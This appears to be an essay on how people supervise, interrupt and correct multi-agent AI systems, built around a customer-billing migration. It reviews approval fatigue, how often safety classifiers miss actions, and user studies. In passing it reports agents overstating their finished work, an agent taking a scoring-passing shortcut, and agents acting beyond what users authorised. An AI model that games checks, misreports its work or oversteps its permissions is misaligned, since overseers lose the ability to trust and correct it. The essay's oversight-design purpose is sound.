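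While a question waits, the agent should continue with work that does not depend on the answer, and keep looking for the answer if searching takes little effort. The subagent that asked about the doubtful pairs could move the balances of the other 380. If it also moved the balances of the doubtful pairs, it would be guessing, and the principal might have to spend effort undoing the moves. If the subagent finds proof that all 32 pairs are duplicates, it should withdraw the question but record the proof so that the principal can check it.

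The last column of the queue holds the default for when the principal is asleep or in a meeting. A default should be the option that does the least harm if wrong, which may not be the option most likely to be right. Splitting a doubtful pair is therefore the safer default, even if the pair is probably one customer. Splitting is also easy to reverse if the agents keep a record of the original pairs.

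Silence should never count as permission for something that needs approval, because the principal may not have seen the question. The default for the old invoice table therefore has to be keeping it, however long the answer takes. The principal should also decide beforehand which kinds of question may have a default that lets work go ahead. Otherwise an agent could get its preferred option by asking at 3 a.m. and setting a 4 a.m. deadline. When a default takes effect, the next report should list it and the deadline for reversing it.

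## Approval requests that a person can judge

A person can click "approve" without judging the request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's approval requests, and that over time they stop paying close attention to what they approve. This decline in attention as requests become frequent and routine is called approval fatigue.

The 93% approval rate does not by itself prove fatigue, because a careful reader would also approve about 93% of the requests if that many deserved it. More direct evidence comes from the practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?*, who described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when they were short of time. A long run of approvals may therefore reflect habit or a deadline, so software would be wrong to treat it as evidence of growing trust.

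Doctors face a similar problem with prescribing software, which warns them about allergies or dangerous drug combinations and lets them override the warning. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. In a 2014 study of outpatient prescriptions, Karen Nanji and colleagues judged about half of the overrides appropriate. High override rates therefore include both sensible dismissals of poor warnings and dismissals of good ones. These rates are not directly comparable with Claude Code's 93%, because a medical alert appears only when the software has found a possible danger, while Claude Code also asks about routine commands.

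### Classifiers that replace most requests

Users who tired of the requests could run the agent in a sandbox, which limits what it can reach but needs new configuration for each new capability, or turn off all requests and have no protection. Anthropic built auto mode as a compromise. In this mode, the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without review. A separate model checks most other actions, including shell commands and the creation of subagents, and blocks those that go beyond what the user authorised. For example, it should stop an agent told to "clean up old branches" from deleting copies of the code that colleagues share.

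The check has two stages. A fast filter gives a yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model reviews the action again, reasoning before it decides. Anthropic measured the errors on its own staff's work and on invented attempts to send data outside the company.

| Error | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked a harmless action (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
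| Missed a real action that went too far (52 cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Missed an invented data leak (1,000 cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. Anthropic says auto mode does not replace careful human review where the stakes are high, which would include deleting a company's invoices.

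When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and the user has to decide. The classifier also checks each brief an agent writes for a subagent, because the brief would look like an instruction from the user inside the subagent.

Cursor, another maker of programming agents, has a similar reviewer. It handles only actions that no standing rule or sandbox already covers, and it can open files to find out what a command would do. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that it blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and that about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once. Some of Cursor's business customers had previously seen about 40% of actions blocked.

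Gomes and McPeak call these early data and give no error rates. A reviewer that blocked 4% of actions at random would have the same block rate. Both companies were also measuring their own products, and neither account estimates how many dangerous actions users had been approving by hand. The figures show that classifiers can greatly reduce the number of requests, but not whether they judge actions better than the tired people they replace.

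### Choosing which requests the person examines

Suppose the agents in a large job make 200 requests, of which 2 are bad. The principal has time to examine 20 and recognises a bad request 90% of the time. If the 20 are a random selection, the principal catches an average of

2 × (20 / 200) × 0.9 = 0.18 bad requests

If a ranking puts both bad requests among the 20, the principal will catch an average of 2 × 0.9 = 1.8, ten times as many for the same effort. A principal who was sent all 200 would catch as many only by staying equally alert throughout. If fatigue cut the recognition rate to 30%, they would catch an average of 0.6.

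Anthropic's error rates suggest roughly how much a classifier could help if it passed its flags to the principal. The fast filter alone would flag about 17 of the 198 harmless requests and 1.9 of the 2 bad ones, so the principal would examine about 19 requests and catch 1.7 bad ones on average. With both stages, the principal would examine two or three requests and catch 1.5 bad ones. Examining the 16 or so extra requests would catch only about 0.2 more bad ones, which is worth the time if a bad request could destroy the invoices but not if it could only misname a file. These rates come from programming work at one company, and a classifier might rank requests about customer records less well.

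### What a request should contain

Good selection is wasted if the principal cannot tell what a request would do. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line. The deletion of the old invoice table might reach the principal like this:

> Allow this command?
>
> python3 finish_migration.py

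An approval prompt can show the command that runs a script without showing that the script deletes a table. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of accidents with agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had allowed all actions without prompts, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. Because the sample contains only accidents, it cannot show how many accidents approval prevented.

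Reading the agent's code afterwards might not reveal the deletion either. As *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out, an action can have effects that never appear in the code an agent produces. The request itself therefore has to tell the principal

- what they are deciding, in one sentence
- what the real alternatives are, including doing nothing
- what would follow from each
- whether anyone could undo it
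- what the evidence is, and what nobody has checked
- what the agent recommends
- what will happen without an answer.

Here is the same request, rewritten for the end of the migration.

> Should we delete the old invoice table today, keep it for 30 days, or keep it permanently? We recommend keeping it for 30 days, and we will keep it if you do not answer. Keeping it costs €40 a month, delays nothing, and lets us delete it later. Deleting it cannot be undone because there is no backup, and it would destroy the only original record of 1,108 invoices that listed no currency, which we treated as euros. All 31,260 invoices are in the new system and the totals match, but we have not compared the attached documents. You can open the comparison to see both tables or run it again.

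This takes about half a minute to read, which is too long for all 200 requests but reasonable for the few selected for a person to review. The alternatives must be ones the principal might choose. A request that offered only deletion today or deletion tomorrow would hide the option of keeping the table.

The evidence in an approval request should not rely on the agent's own account. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) suggests screenshots or short video replays, which let people check how an agent did a task without reading its raw log. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that prompts show whether the user could recover from the action. That may be the most useful line in the request, because it lets the user see that deleting cannot be reversed, while waiting does little harm.

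### Whether explanations improve the decision

The evidence and the recommendation explain the request, but an explanation can also make a wrong recommendation more convincing. When a person accepts a wrong answer from an AI, researchers call it over-reliance. Three older studies measured this in people who got AI advice on single questions, so they are evidence about people rather than current agents.

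For *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer questions from a law school admission test. The researchers chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that each could correct the other. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw highlighted words explaining the answer were right 88%.

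In all three tasks, explaining the AI's answer brought no significant improvement over showing its confidence. On the beer reviews and the law questions, explanations led people to do worse when the AI was wrong. This did not happen on the book reviews, perhaps because most people could spot the AI's mistakes there unaided.

Making people think before they see an AI's suggestion can help them judge it. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to click to see them, give their own answer first, or wait 30 seconds. The table shows the results for the meals the AI got wrong.

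| Help from the AI | Chose the right ingredient | Followed the AI's wrong choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | – |
| Suggestion and explanation at once | 8% | 64% |
| Suggestion and explanation after a click, an answer or a wait | 27% | 48% |

Across all the meals, people got 56% and 57% of ingredients right with the two kinds of help, compared with 42% when working alone. The extra step protected people from the AI's mistakes without improving their overall accuracy. People who trusted and liked the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. But no group saw the suggestions without explanations, so the experiment cannot show that the explanations caused the harm.

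For an irreversible act, the principal could likewise choose an answer before seeing the recommendation. The rewritten request partly supports this by putting the recommendation after the evidence. Requiring the principal to answer first on every request would add work to a system that is already tiring them.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, found conditions under which explanations do help. In five experiments, 731 people had to work out which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI, whose accuracy was usually 80%, suggested an exit, and some people also saw its path highlighted. The highlighting reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes (50 squares by 50) but made no notable difference in small and medium ones. Further experiments found less over-reliance when the explanation was easier to check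 and when correct answers paid more.

Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit. In a large maze, following the AI's highlighted path is much easier than searching for the exit. The researchers also made every wrong path cross a wall, so anyone who followed it could see the mistake. An agent's explanation of a bad decision may contain no such visible flaw.

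### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Suppose there is a 1 in 500 chance that the new billing system is missing data that exists only in the old table, and that losing this data would create 200 hours of work. Checking the copy is worth up to 200 / 500 = 0.4 hours, or 24 minutes. If the principal would need an hour to compare the tables unaided, skipping the check is reasonable. But checking might take only three minutes if the request links to a comparison that lists every unmatched invoice, which makes it clearly worthwhile.

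A paragraph about how thoroughly the agents verified the copy would take 20 seconds to read, but the check would still take an hour. The principal would probably feel more confident without having better reason to be, because the paragraph could read the same if 56 invoices were missing. An explanation that would read the same if the agent were wrong can persuade the principal but can't help them judge whether the agent is right. The comparison would help because it would list the missing invoices.

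### Experiments with people reviewing agents

Recent experiments have found similar problems when people review agents that carry out whole tasks. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of 12 people each with Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and displays its plan, actions and screenshots. In the first study, people supervised three jobs at once. Excluding runs that hit technical errors or ran out of time, the person and agent together produced wrong results for 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 recipe collections and 10 of 12 comparisons of aquarium ticket prices. One person read in the log that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, although the cart held only two.

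The researchers then compared three ways of summarising finished work. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process. The final design set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With it, people found errors 0.65 standard deviations faster, but their accuracy rose by only 0.18 standard deviations, which the researchers did not consider meaningful. When people missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right. Twelve people are too few to rule out a modest gain in accuracy. Still, the result suggests that how quickly people answer and how sure they feel may be poor measures of a request format.

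People who accepted a wrong answer often justified it by saying the agent's process had been "reasonable". A request to delete the invoice table should therefore give the result of the comparison, not just describe the sensible steps that led to it.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether people do better when they settle some permissions beforehand. 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action, another had a model review each one, and the third set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

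The group with rules answered fewer requests, 10.9 per person instead of 18, but did not reliably save time once the time spent setting the rules was included. It also blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the overreach than people who were asked to approve every action, and 14.5 points less than the model. People had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most of the decisions. People approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group.

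The 35 people with four rules each faced a total of 245 overreaching actions and blocked about 40% of them. If the published differences are in percentage points, people asked to approve each action blocked about 60%, and the model about 54%. Fatigue is unlikely to explain why people who saw every action still missed so many, since they had only 18 requests. The groups differed in several ways, so the experiment does not show why people with rules approved more overreaching actions, but it does show that reducing the number of requests is not enough to make people judge the remaining ones well.

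### Whether a person in the loop is enough

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) argues that adding an approval step often creates only the appearance of oversight. To intervene effectively, a person must know what the system can do, observe what it is doing and have real control over it. Passi and Singh find that builders tend to provide ways to intervene, such as a pause button or a confirmation prompt, but neglect the knowledge and observation a person needs to use them. The person may then become a "moral crumple zone", someone blamed for a failure they had no realistic chance of preventing.

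The evidence comes from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that was testing agents on ordinary research tasks. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the group. Instead, it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and passed. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had worked. Someone asked to approve only the final numbers would have had no reason to refuse.

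A check on the step that matters is different from a general description of an agent's process, so this case need not conflict with the finding that such descriptions encourage over-reliance. In another task at the same laboratory, an agent had to classify the movements of a fly's legs. The lead researcher first looked at a plot of the left and right legs, which should alternate when a fly walks. If they did not, something had already gone wrong. The plot takes seconds to read and can expose an error, but it would not reveal labels shifted by a single video frame, a mistake the researcher also described.

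The best reply to Passi and Singh is that their objection applies to badly supported approval, and they also say that users remain necessary. In the laboratory, people found the shortcut that the automatic scoring had missed. People and classifiers may also miss different things. If Yan's approvers and model made independent errors, using both would block about 82% of the overreach, compared with 60% for one alone and 54% for the other. The real figure would probably be lower, because some actions look harmless to both.

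Better requests can provide much of the observation that Passi and Singh find lacking, but they cannot provide time, authority or expertise. Passi and Singh therefore want organisations to specify who may halt an agent or make it redo its work, and to give those people time and training. In the migration, the accountant who knows which firms share a bookkeeper should decide on the doubtful customer pairs, even if the principal set the job. If the company gives the principal two minutes between meetings to decide, they may approve a well-written request as automatically as they would the raw command.

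## How a person interrupts, catches up and redirects the work

Suppose the principal approved the merge rule that way at ten o'clock, between two meetings. At half past eleven they look up a customer in the new system and find her husband's unpaid invoices under her name. They now have to stop the agents using the rule, find out what those agents have done with it, and replace it throughout the tree.

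### Stopping the agents

A stop instruction can travel down the tree as a message, from the orchestrator to the workstream agents and then to the subagents. But an agent reads messages only between steps. If each step takes 30 seconds, the message waits an average of 15 seconds at each of the three levels, so a subagent reads it after about 45 seconds. In that time, 20 busy subagents would take about 30 more steps in total. An agent could also misread the message or change it when passing it on.

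It is quicker and safer for the program that runs the agents' commands to refuse new commands. This works at every level at once and does not depend on the agents' cooperation. The program also has to refuse to create new agents, because an orchestrator that sees a subagent fall silent might give the same work to a replacement. Scripts and scheduled jobs have to be stopped separately. For example, a script that an agent started to copy invoices in the background will keep running after the agent has stopped.

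Some actions have to finish before an agent can stop. To move a balance, an agent subtracts it from one record and adds it to another, and stopping between the two steps would leave the money in neither. Databases avoid this by grouping such changes into a transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all. An agent should likewise complete or undo the small unit of work it has started, such as one invoice of the 31,260 it is copying, and begin nothing new. But if the action itself is doing the damage, such as posting reminders to the wrong customers, the principal needs an immediate stop, even if someone has to sort out a half-finished batch later.

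If the principal pauses only the agents that use merged records, the other agents need to know that the pause is deliberate. Otherwise, an agent waiting for a merged record might report a fault, keep retrying or do the merge itself by the old rule. Finished work can also go out of date during a long pause, because customers keep paying their invoices in the old system. If 12 payments arrive every hour, a three-hour pause could leave up to 36 copied balances wrong, so the agents should check for changes before they continue.

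The principal also has to know that the work has stopped, and a message such as "stop sent" does not show that. After the principal stops the whole tree, a useful display might show that 52 of the 55 agents have stopped, two are finishing a transfer and one has not answered. The agent that has not answered may still be working. Agents' reports can be wrong, so the display should also use the database's own log. If the log shows no changes to customer records for several minutes, the stop has probably worked.

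This advice comes from how databases and message queues work, and nobody appears to have tested it on people supervising a large task tree. The systems in the user studies below had at most a handful of agents per team.

### What the returning person has forgotten or never knew

At half past eleven, the principal needs some information they already knew at ten, such as their instruction to the agents that two invoices to one customer are better than one invoice to the wrong customer. They also need information they never had, such as how many customers the agents have merged and whether any balances have moved.

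Psychologists who study interruptions have mostly looked at forgetting. Erik Altmann and Gregory Trafton proposed in 2002 that a suspended goal fades from memory unless the person rehearses it before leaving or encounters a reminder on returning. In a 2003 experiment, they and two colleagues found that people who had eight seconds' warning of an interruption resumed their task faster than people who had none.

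Even very short interruptions can make people lose their place. In 2014, Altmann, Trafton and Zachary Hambrick had 300 people repeat a seven-step procedure from memory and interrupted them with a brief typing task. Interruptions averaging 4.4 seconds tripled the rate at which people then did the wrong step. A principal could make a similar mistake by assuming that the balances have not moved yet. A note of what the principal last decided and meant to do next should help. But in these experiments the task waited for the person, while the agents have been working for an hour and a half, so a principal who remembers exactly where they left off knows only how things stood at ten o'clock.

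Studies of automation are closer to the case of a person who never knew the state of the work. When Endsley and Kiris had people take over from a failed expert system, those who had worked under full automation understood the situation less well, although they perceived the basic facts just as well. A principal can likewise read that the agents merged 412 pairs without realizing that this puts one customer's debts under another's name.

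Drivers who take over from automated cars respond quickly but need longer to regain full control. In 2019, Bo Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies and found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to take over, and longer if they were using a handheld device. But in a 2014 simulator study by Natasha Merat and colleagues, drivers took around 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. How fast a principal presses "pause" is therefore a poor measure of how soon they can give a sensible instruction. Unlike a driver, whose car keeps moving, the principal can usually stop the agents first and then take ten minutes to read.

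The best evidence about briefing someone who is new to a situation comes from hospitals. In a 2014 study, Amy Starmer and colleagues introduced a handover programme called I-PASS for trainee doctors at nine children's hospitals. The outgoing doctor tells the incoming doctor how ill the patient is, summarises the case, lists what remains to be done, and explains what might happen and how to respond. The incoming doctor then repeats the main points back.

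The researchers compared 10,740 admissions before and after the change.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors per 100 admissions | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable injuries from care per 100 admissions | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Minutes of spoken handover per patient | 2.4 | 2.5 |

Unpreventable injuries hardly changed, which makes it less likely that the later patients were simply healthier. However, the study had no control hospitals, and errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals studied. The programme also included training, observation and feedback, so the handover format may explain only part of the improvement.

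A fixed order, a plan for what might go wrong and a summary by the receiver should all be useful in a task tree. Making the handover honest is harder, because agents often claim to have done more than they have, whereas a doctor who is unsure can usually say so and a colleague can question them face to face. An incoming doctor also knows medicine, but the principal may know little about the subject of the work, such as databases.

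Developers already find it hard to catch up with agents. Before their experiment, Long and colleagues asked their 16 participants about their usual work with several agents. Fifteen had difficulty reconstructing the agents' decisions, and 11 had trouble recalling what the agents had already done. *Magentic-UI* (2025) includes a study of the web agent of that name, in which 12 people each ran three tasks at once. Four said it was easy to return to a task, partly because the system summarised what it had done. Two found it difficult, and two others asked for a summary of the current state of every task.

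### The re-entry briefing

These findings suggest a short briefing, written for the moment when the person returns. An ordinary progress report describes the job, whereas this one starts from what the principal last saw. It should cover

- the present state, including what has stopped and what is still running
- what has changed since the last visit, and what the changes mean
- which decisions are open
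- what will happen next if the principal does nothing.

Perception depends mainly on the present state, comprehension on the meaning of the changes, and projection on what will happen next. The briefing should also remind the principal of any earlier instruction that is relevant to the problem. A briefing for the migration might look like this.

> This briefing describes the work as of 11:36. At 10:00 you approved merging customers who share an e-mail address, and at 11:30 you stopped the merge. The merge and all work that uses merged customers have stopped, and no transfer is half-finished. File exports and the search for missing currencies are still running. We merged 412 pairs before you stopped us. We then compared their tax numbers, which differ in 9 pairs and are missing in 23, so up to 32 pairs may each be two different customers. We have moved the balances of 20 of these 32 pairs.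 At 11:10 we posted a payment reminder that lists one customer's debts under another's name, and we cannot recall it. Should we split all 32 pairs, or only the 9 whose tax numbers differ? We recommend splitting all 32, because you told us this morning that two invoices to one customer are better than one to the wrong customer. If you do nothing, the merge will stay stopped and the exports will finish at about 12:15. If the balances are not ready by 17:00, we will postpone tonight's billing run.

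The principal can read this briefing in about a minute. It should come from the logs and the database, not from the merging subagent's account. The principal then replies in their own words, for example "Split all 32, keep the other 380, and show me five of them before you move any balances." If the reply does not fit the briefing, the orchestrator can clear up the misunderstanding before any agent acts on it.

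### Editing the plan

*Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) defines steerability as an agent's ability to expose and respond to human control throughout a task, and argues that current coding agents support it only weakly. Several experimental systems were designed to support it better.

In Magentic-UI, an orchestrator directs agents that browse the web, write code and read files. The plan is a list of plain-language steps that the user can edit before work starts. The user can also pause the agents at any time, change upcoming steps, or take over the browser. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues appear to have used the 12 sessions from Magentic-UI's user study in their first study of how people check an agent's work.

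Ten of the 12 participants tried to change the plan during a run, with mixed success. Three were disappointed that the system did not take up their changes, and one said it seemed to have "a set idea of what it wanted to do". Four wanted to correct a completed step and rerun the task from there, especially when the error had happened while they were looking elsewhere. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the controls improved people's results.

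An editable plan also helps only if the mistake is visible in it, and the migration plan left out the merge rule. *Magentic-UI* likewise reports that agents often did more within a step than the step's description implied.

*Cocoa* (2024) describes a research assistant that lets people edit the results of a step as well as the plan. For example, someone can remove irrelevant papers from a search and have the agent run the later steps on what remains. Sixteen researchers each used Cocoa for one question from their own projects and an ordinary chat assistant for another. The median rating for how easily they could steer the assistant was 4 out of 5 for Cocoa and 3 for the chat, and nobody rated Cocoa lower. Ratings of ease of use and general usefulness did not differ significantly.

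People also spent less of the session passively inspecting results with Cocoa (34%) than with the chat (54%). They spent 15% of it working on the agent's results with Cocoa, compared with 3% trying to get the chat to revise its answers. If people understand work better when they take part in it, as Endsley and Kiris concluded, this more active role should also help them catch up. *Cocoa* did not test that, and it measured usefulness with ratings rather than by checking the research itself.

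Participants disagreed about when to step in. Some ran one step at a time, and one participant explained that correcting an early step after the whole plan had run would mean rerunning the later steps. Others let the agent continue while they read, because they could always go back. Going back takes little more than computing time in a literature search, but in the migration a later step may already have sent a letter.

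### Going back to an earlier state

*From Watching to Steering* reports interviews with 12 experienced users of coding agents, who found the usual ways of correcting a mistake partway through a run too coarse. They could let the agent continue, which could spread the error, or restart it and lose work that was already right. The researchers' tool, VibeTrace, lets the user choose an earlier step, add a correction and start a new branch of the work from there. In a controlled study, VibeTrace's display of the agent's steps helped people understand a run and diagnose errors better than ordinary logs did. However, knowing where an agent went wrong does not guarantee that a new instruction will correct the error.

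*Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could do both. Its tool, AGDebugger, saves each agent's state before that agent processes a new message. The user can pause the team, return to any earlier message, edit it and let the agents continue from that point. The old run remains available for comparison.

The researchers used two runs in which a team of five agents had given a wrong answer. The agents had exchanged 71 messages in one run, which asked for a statistic about a baseball player from 1977, and 90 in the other. Six people looked for the errors and spent about 10 of their 15 minutes reading before they edited anything. Eight others then received a list of those errors and had 30 minutes to steer one of the teams to the right answer.

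Only two of the eight participants succeeded, although they knew what had gone wrong. They still rated being able to go back 4.9 out of 5. Of their 24 edits, 14 made an instruction more specific. Both successful participants had edited a message near the beginning of the run. Two successes are very weak evidence that early edits work better, but it is plausible, because a model that reads a long conversation may give more weight to the many old messages than to one new correction near the end. This is a reason to correct the merging subagent's brief, or to start a new subagent with a corrected brief, rather than add "use tax numbers instead" after an hour of work on e-mail addresses.

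A saved state never covers everything. AGDebugger returns its web agent to the right page and scroll position, but it cannot undo changes the website has made since then, and no tool can unsend an e-mail. In the migration, restoring the database to its state at 10:04 would remove the wrong merges, but also the 380 that are probably right and everything else the agents have written since. The agents would have to be restored to the same point. Otherwise, an agent whose history includes moving a balance would skip that step, even though the restored database shows the balance in its old place.

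### Speaking directly to a subagent

The quickest way to correct a mistake seems to be to message the subagent that made it. AGDebugger lets users message one agent or all of them. Direct contact is often best for questions. The principal can ask the merging subagent which fields it compared, get the answer without two other agents paraphrasing it, and check it against the subagent's log.

Direct instructions are more dangerous. Suppose the principal tells the merging subagent to start matching on tax numbers, and it does. The orchestrator's plan and the workstream agent's brief still specify e-mail addresses. A sibling subagent keeps moving balances from the old list of merged pairs. Another sibling matches suppliers by e-mail address because its brief contains the same instruction. When the merging subagent reports its results, the workstream agent may notice the departure from the brief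 and tell it to return to the old rule. If the merging subagent runs out of context, its replacement will start from the old brief.

The principal may also not know how to instruct a particular agent. In the AGDebugger study, some participants told the web agent to visit three sites before replying, but the change failed because the agent could handle only one task per instruction. An orchestrator with information about what its subagents can do should be better at turning a correction into briefs they can carry out.

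The principal should therefore give the new rule to the highest agent whose instructions are wrong, here the orchestrator. A shared record of decisions helps the rest of the tree follow the change. It might contain "Rule 7, version 2: merge customers only if their tax numbers match. Replaces version 1 from 11:40." Every brief that uses the rule would cite its version, and an ordinary program could hold back any merge that cites the old one. If the principal must instruct a subagent directly in an emergency, the system should copy the instruction to the orchestrator and pause the sibling agents that depend on it.

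Sending the correction to every agent would also reach the siblings, but most of the 55 agents don't need it, and one that exports files might try to apply it. AGDebugger puts each new message at the end of a queue, and the agents process messages in order. In a system like that, a correction could wait behind more work based on the old rule, so the principal should pause the affected agents before sending it.

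### Tracing everything that used the old rule

A new rule changes future merges but does not repair earlier work. In the checking experiment by Zhou and colleagues, participants looked for the first wrong step and had the agent redo everything after it. That is sensible for one agent working through a single sequence. But in the task tree, much of the work after 10:05 is unrelated to customers, and redoing it would waste time and could introduce new errors.

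The orchestrator can instead trace everything the mistake affected. It lists every record the old rule produced, then everything agents made from those records, and repeats the search until it finds nothing more. For each item, it checks whether the new rule would have given a different result.

| What used the old rule | Items to correct | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Merged customers | 32 of 412 pairs | Split them |
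| Moved balances | 20 pairs | Take the figures from the old system and move them again |
| Draft invoices | 14 | Delete them and write new ones |
| Posted reminders | 1 | Have a person contact the customers |

One agent should split the customers before another rewrites the invoices, or the new invoices will repeat the mistake. A person should handle the reminder, because the agents cannot undo it and the company may owe somebody an apology for disclosing their debts.

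The search works only if agents record what they used. If the records contain 90% of the links between one piece of work and the next, the search will find about 73% of the items that are three links away (0.9³). A second check should therefore start from the results. An ordinary program can search all the invoices for any that combine debts from two old customer numbers, whether or not an agent recorded where the figures came from. The orchestrator should also search the briefs for the rule, which would find the subagent that merges suppliers.

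### Handing control back and checking that the correction worked

If the principal has changed anything by hand, the agents need that information before they resume. When someone takes over the browser in Magentic-UI, the screen shows that they are in control, along with a request to tell the agent about any changes. In the migration, the principal might have split the married couple's merged record. An agent that still has the old list could merge the two records again, or stop with an error because the merged record no longer exists.

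Before restarting, the orchestrator should restate the correction in its own words, say which agents it affects and say what each will do first. This is the hospital read-back in the other direction. It should be brief, and it should not make the principal approve the same change twice. Three people in the Magentic-UI study thought it excessive to have to approve a new plan after requesting the change themselves. For most corrections, a summary that takes effect unless the principal objects would be enough, but not for corrections that involve deleting or sending anything.

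The merging subagent should resume first, on the 32 doubtful pairs. The agents that move balances can resume once the principal has looked at a few results, and the rest of the branch can follow. In that order, a failed correction would spoil a few records instead of several hundred.

An agent that repeats a correction accurately may still not follow it. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 165 web tasks, such as shopping online or managing a software project. They interrupted each run at 60% of the length of an earlier uninterrupted run, then added a requirement, corrected a mistake in the request or withdrew a condition. After receiving an added requirement, Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the six, completed 55% of the tasks, and Mistral Large 3, the weakest, completed 22%. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 13% when nobody told it about the new requirement.

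The updates clearly helped, but even the best model failed nearly half the tasks. Some of those failures probably had nothing to do with the interruption, because the tasks were hard and the comparison runs never had the full request from the start. Newer models may also do better. Success rates rose quickly over roughly the first ten actions after the update and then levelled off. If the merging subagent takes a step every 30 seconds, the principal could check after about five minutes. A correction that has had no effect by then is unlikely to start working on its own.

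The dashboard that Long and colleagues built helped people notice agents that had finished or needed them, but did not measurably help them redirect those agents. In Epperson and colleagues' AGDebugger study, participants were often unsure whether an edit had worked. Its effect might appear only several messages later, and a model can behave differently on a second run even without an edit. The researchers suggest running the same edit several times to check that the result is reliable. This can be done on a copy of the customer records, but not when each run sends letters to real customers.

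The best test of the merge rule is the case that exposed the mistake. The principal opens the couple's records and checks that there are two, each with the right invoices. But that case could have been fixed separately, so a program should also compare the tax numbers in every pair that is still merged. The check passes only if both numbers are present and match in every pair. The program should repeat the comparison after the balances have moved and again before the billing run, in case an agent with the old brief has merged the customers again.
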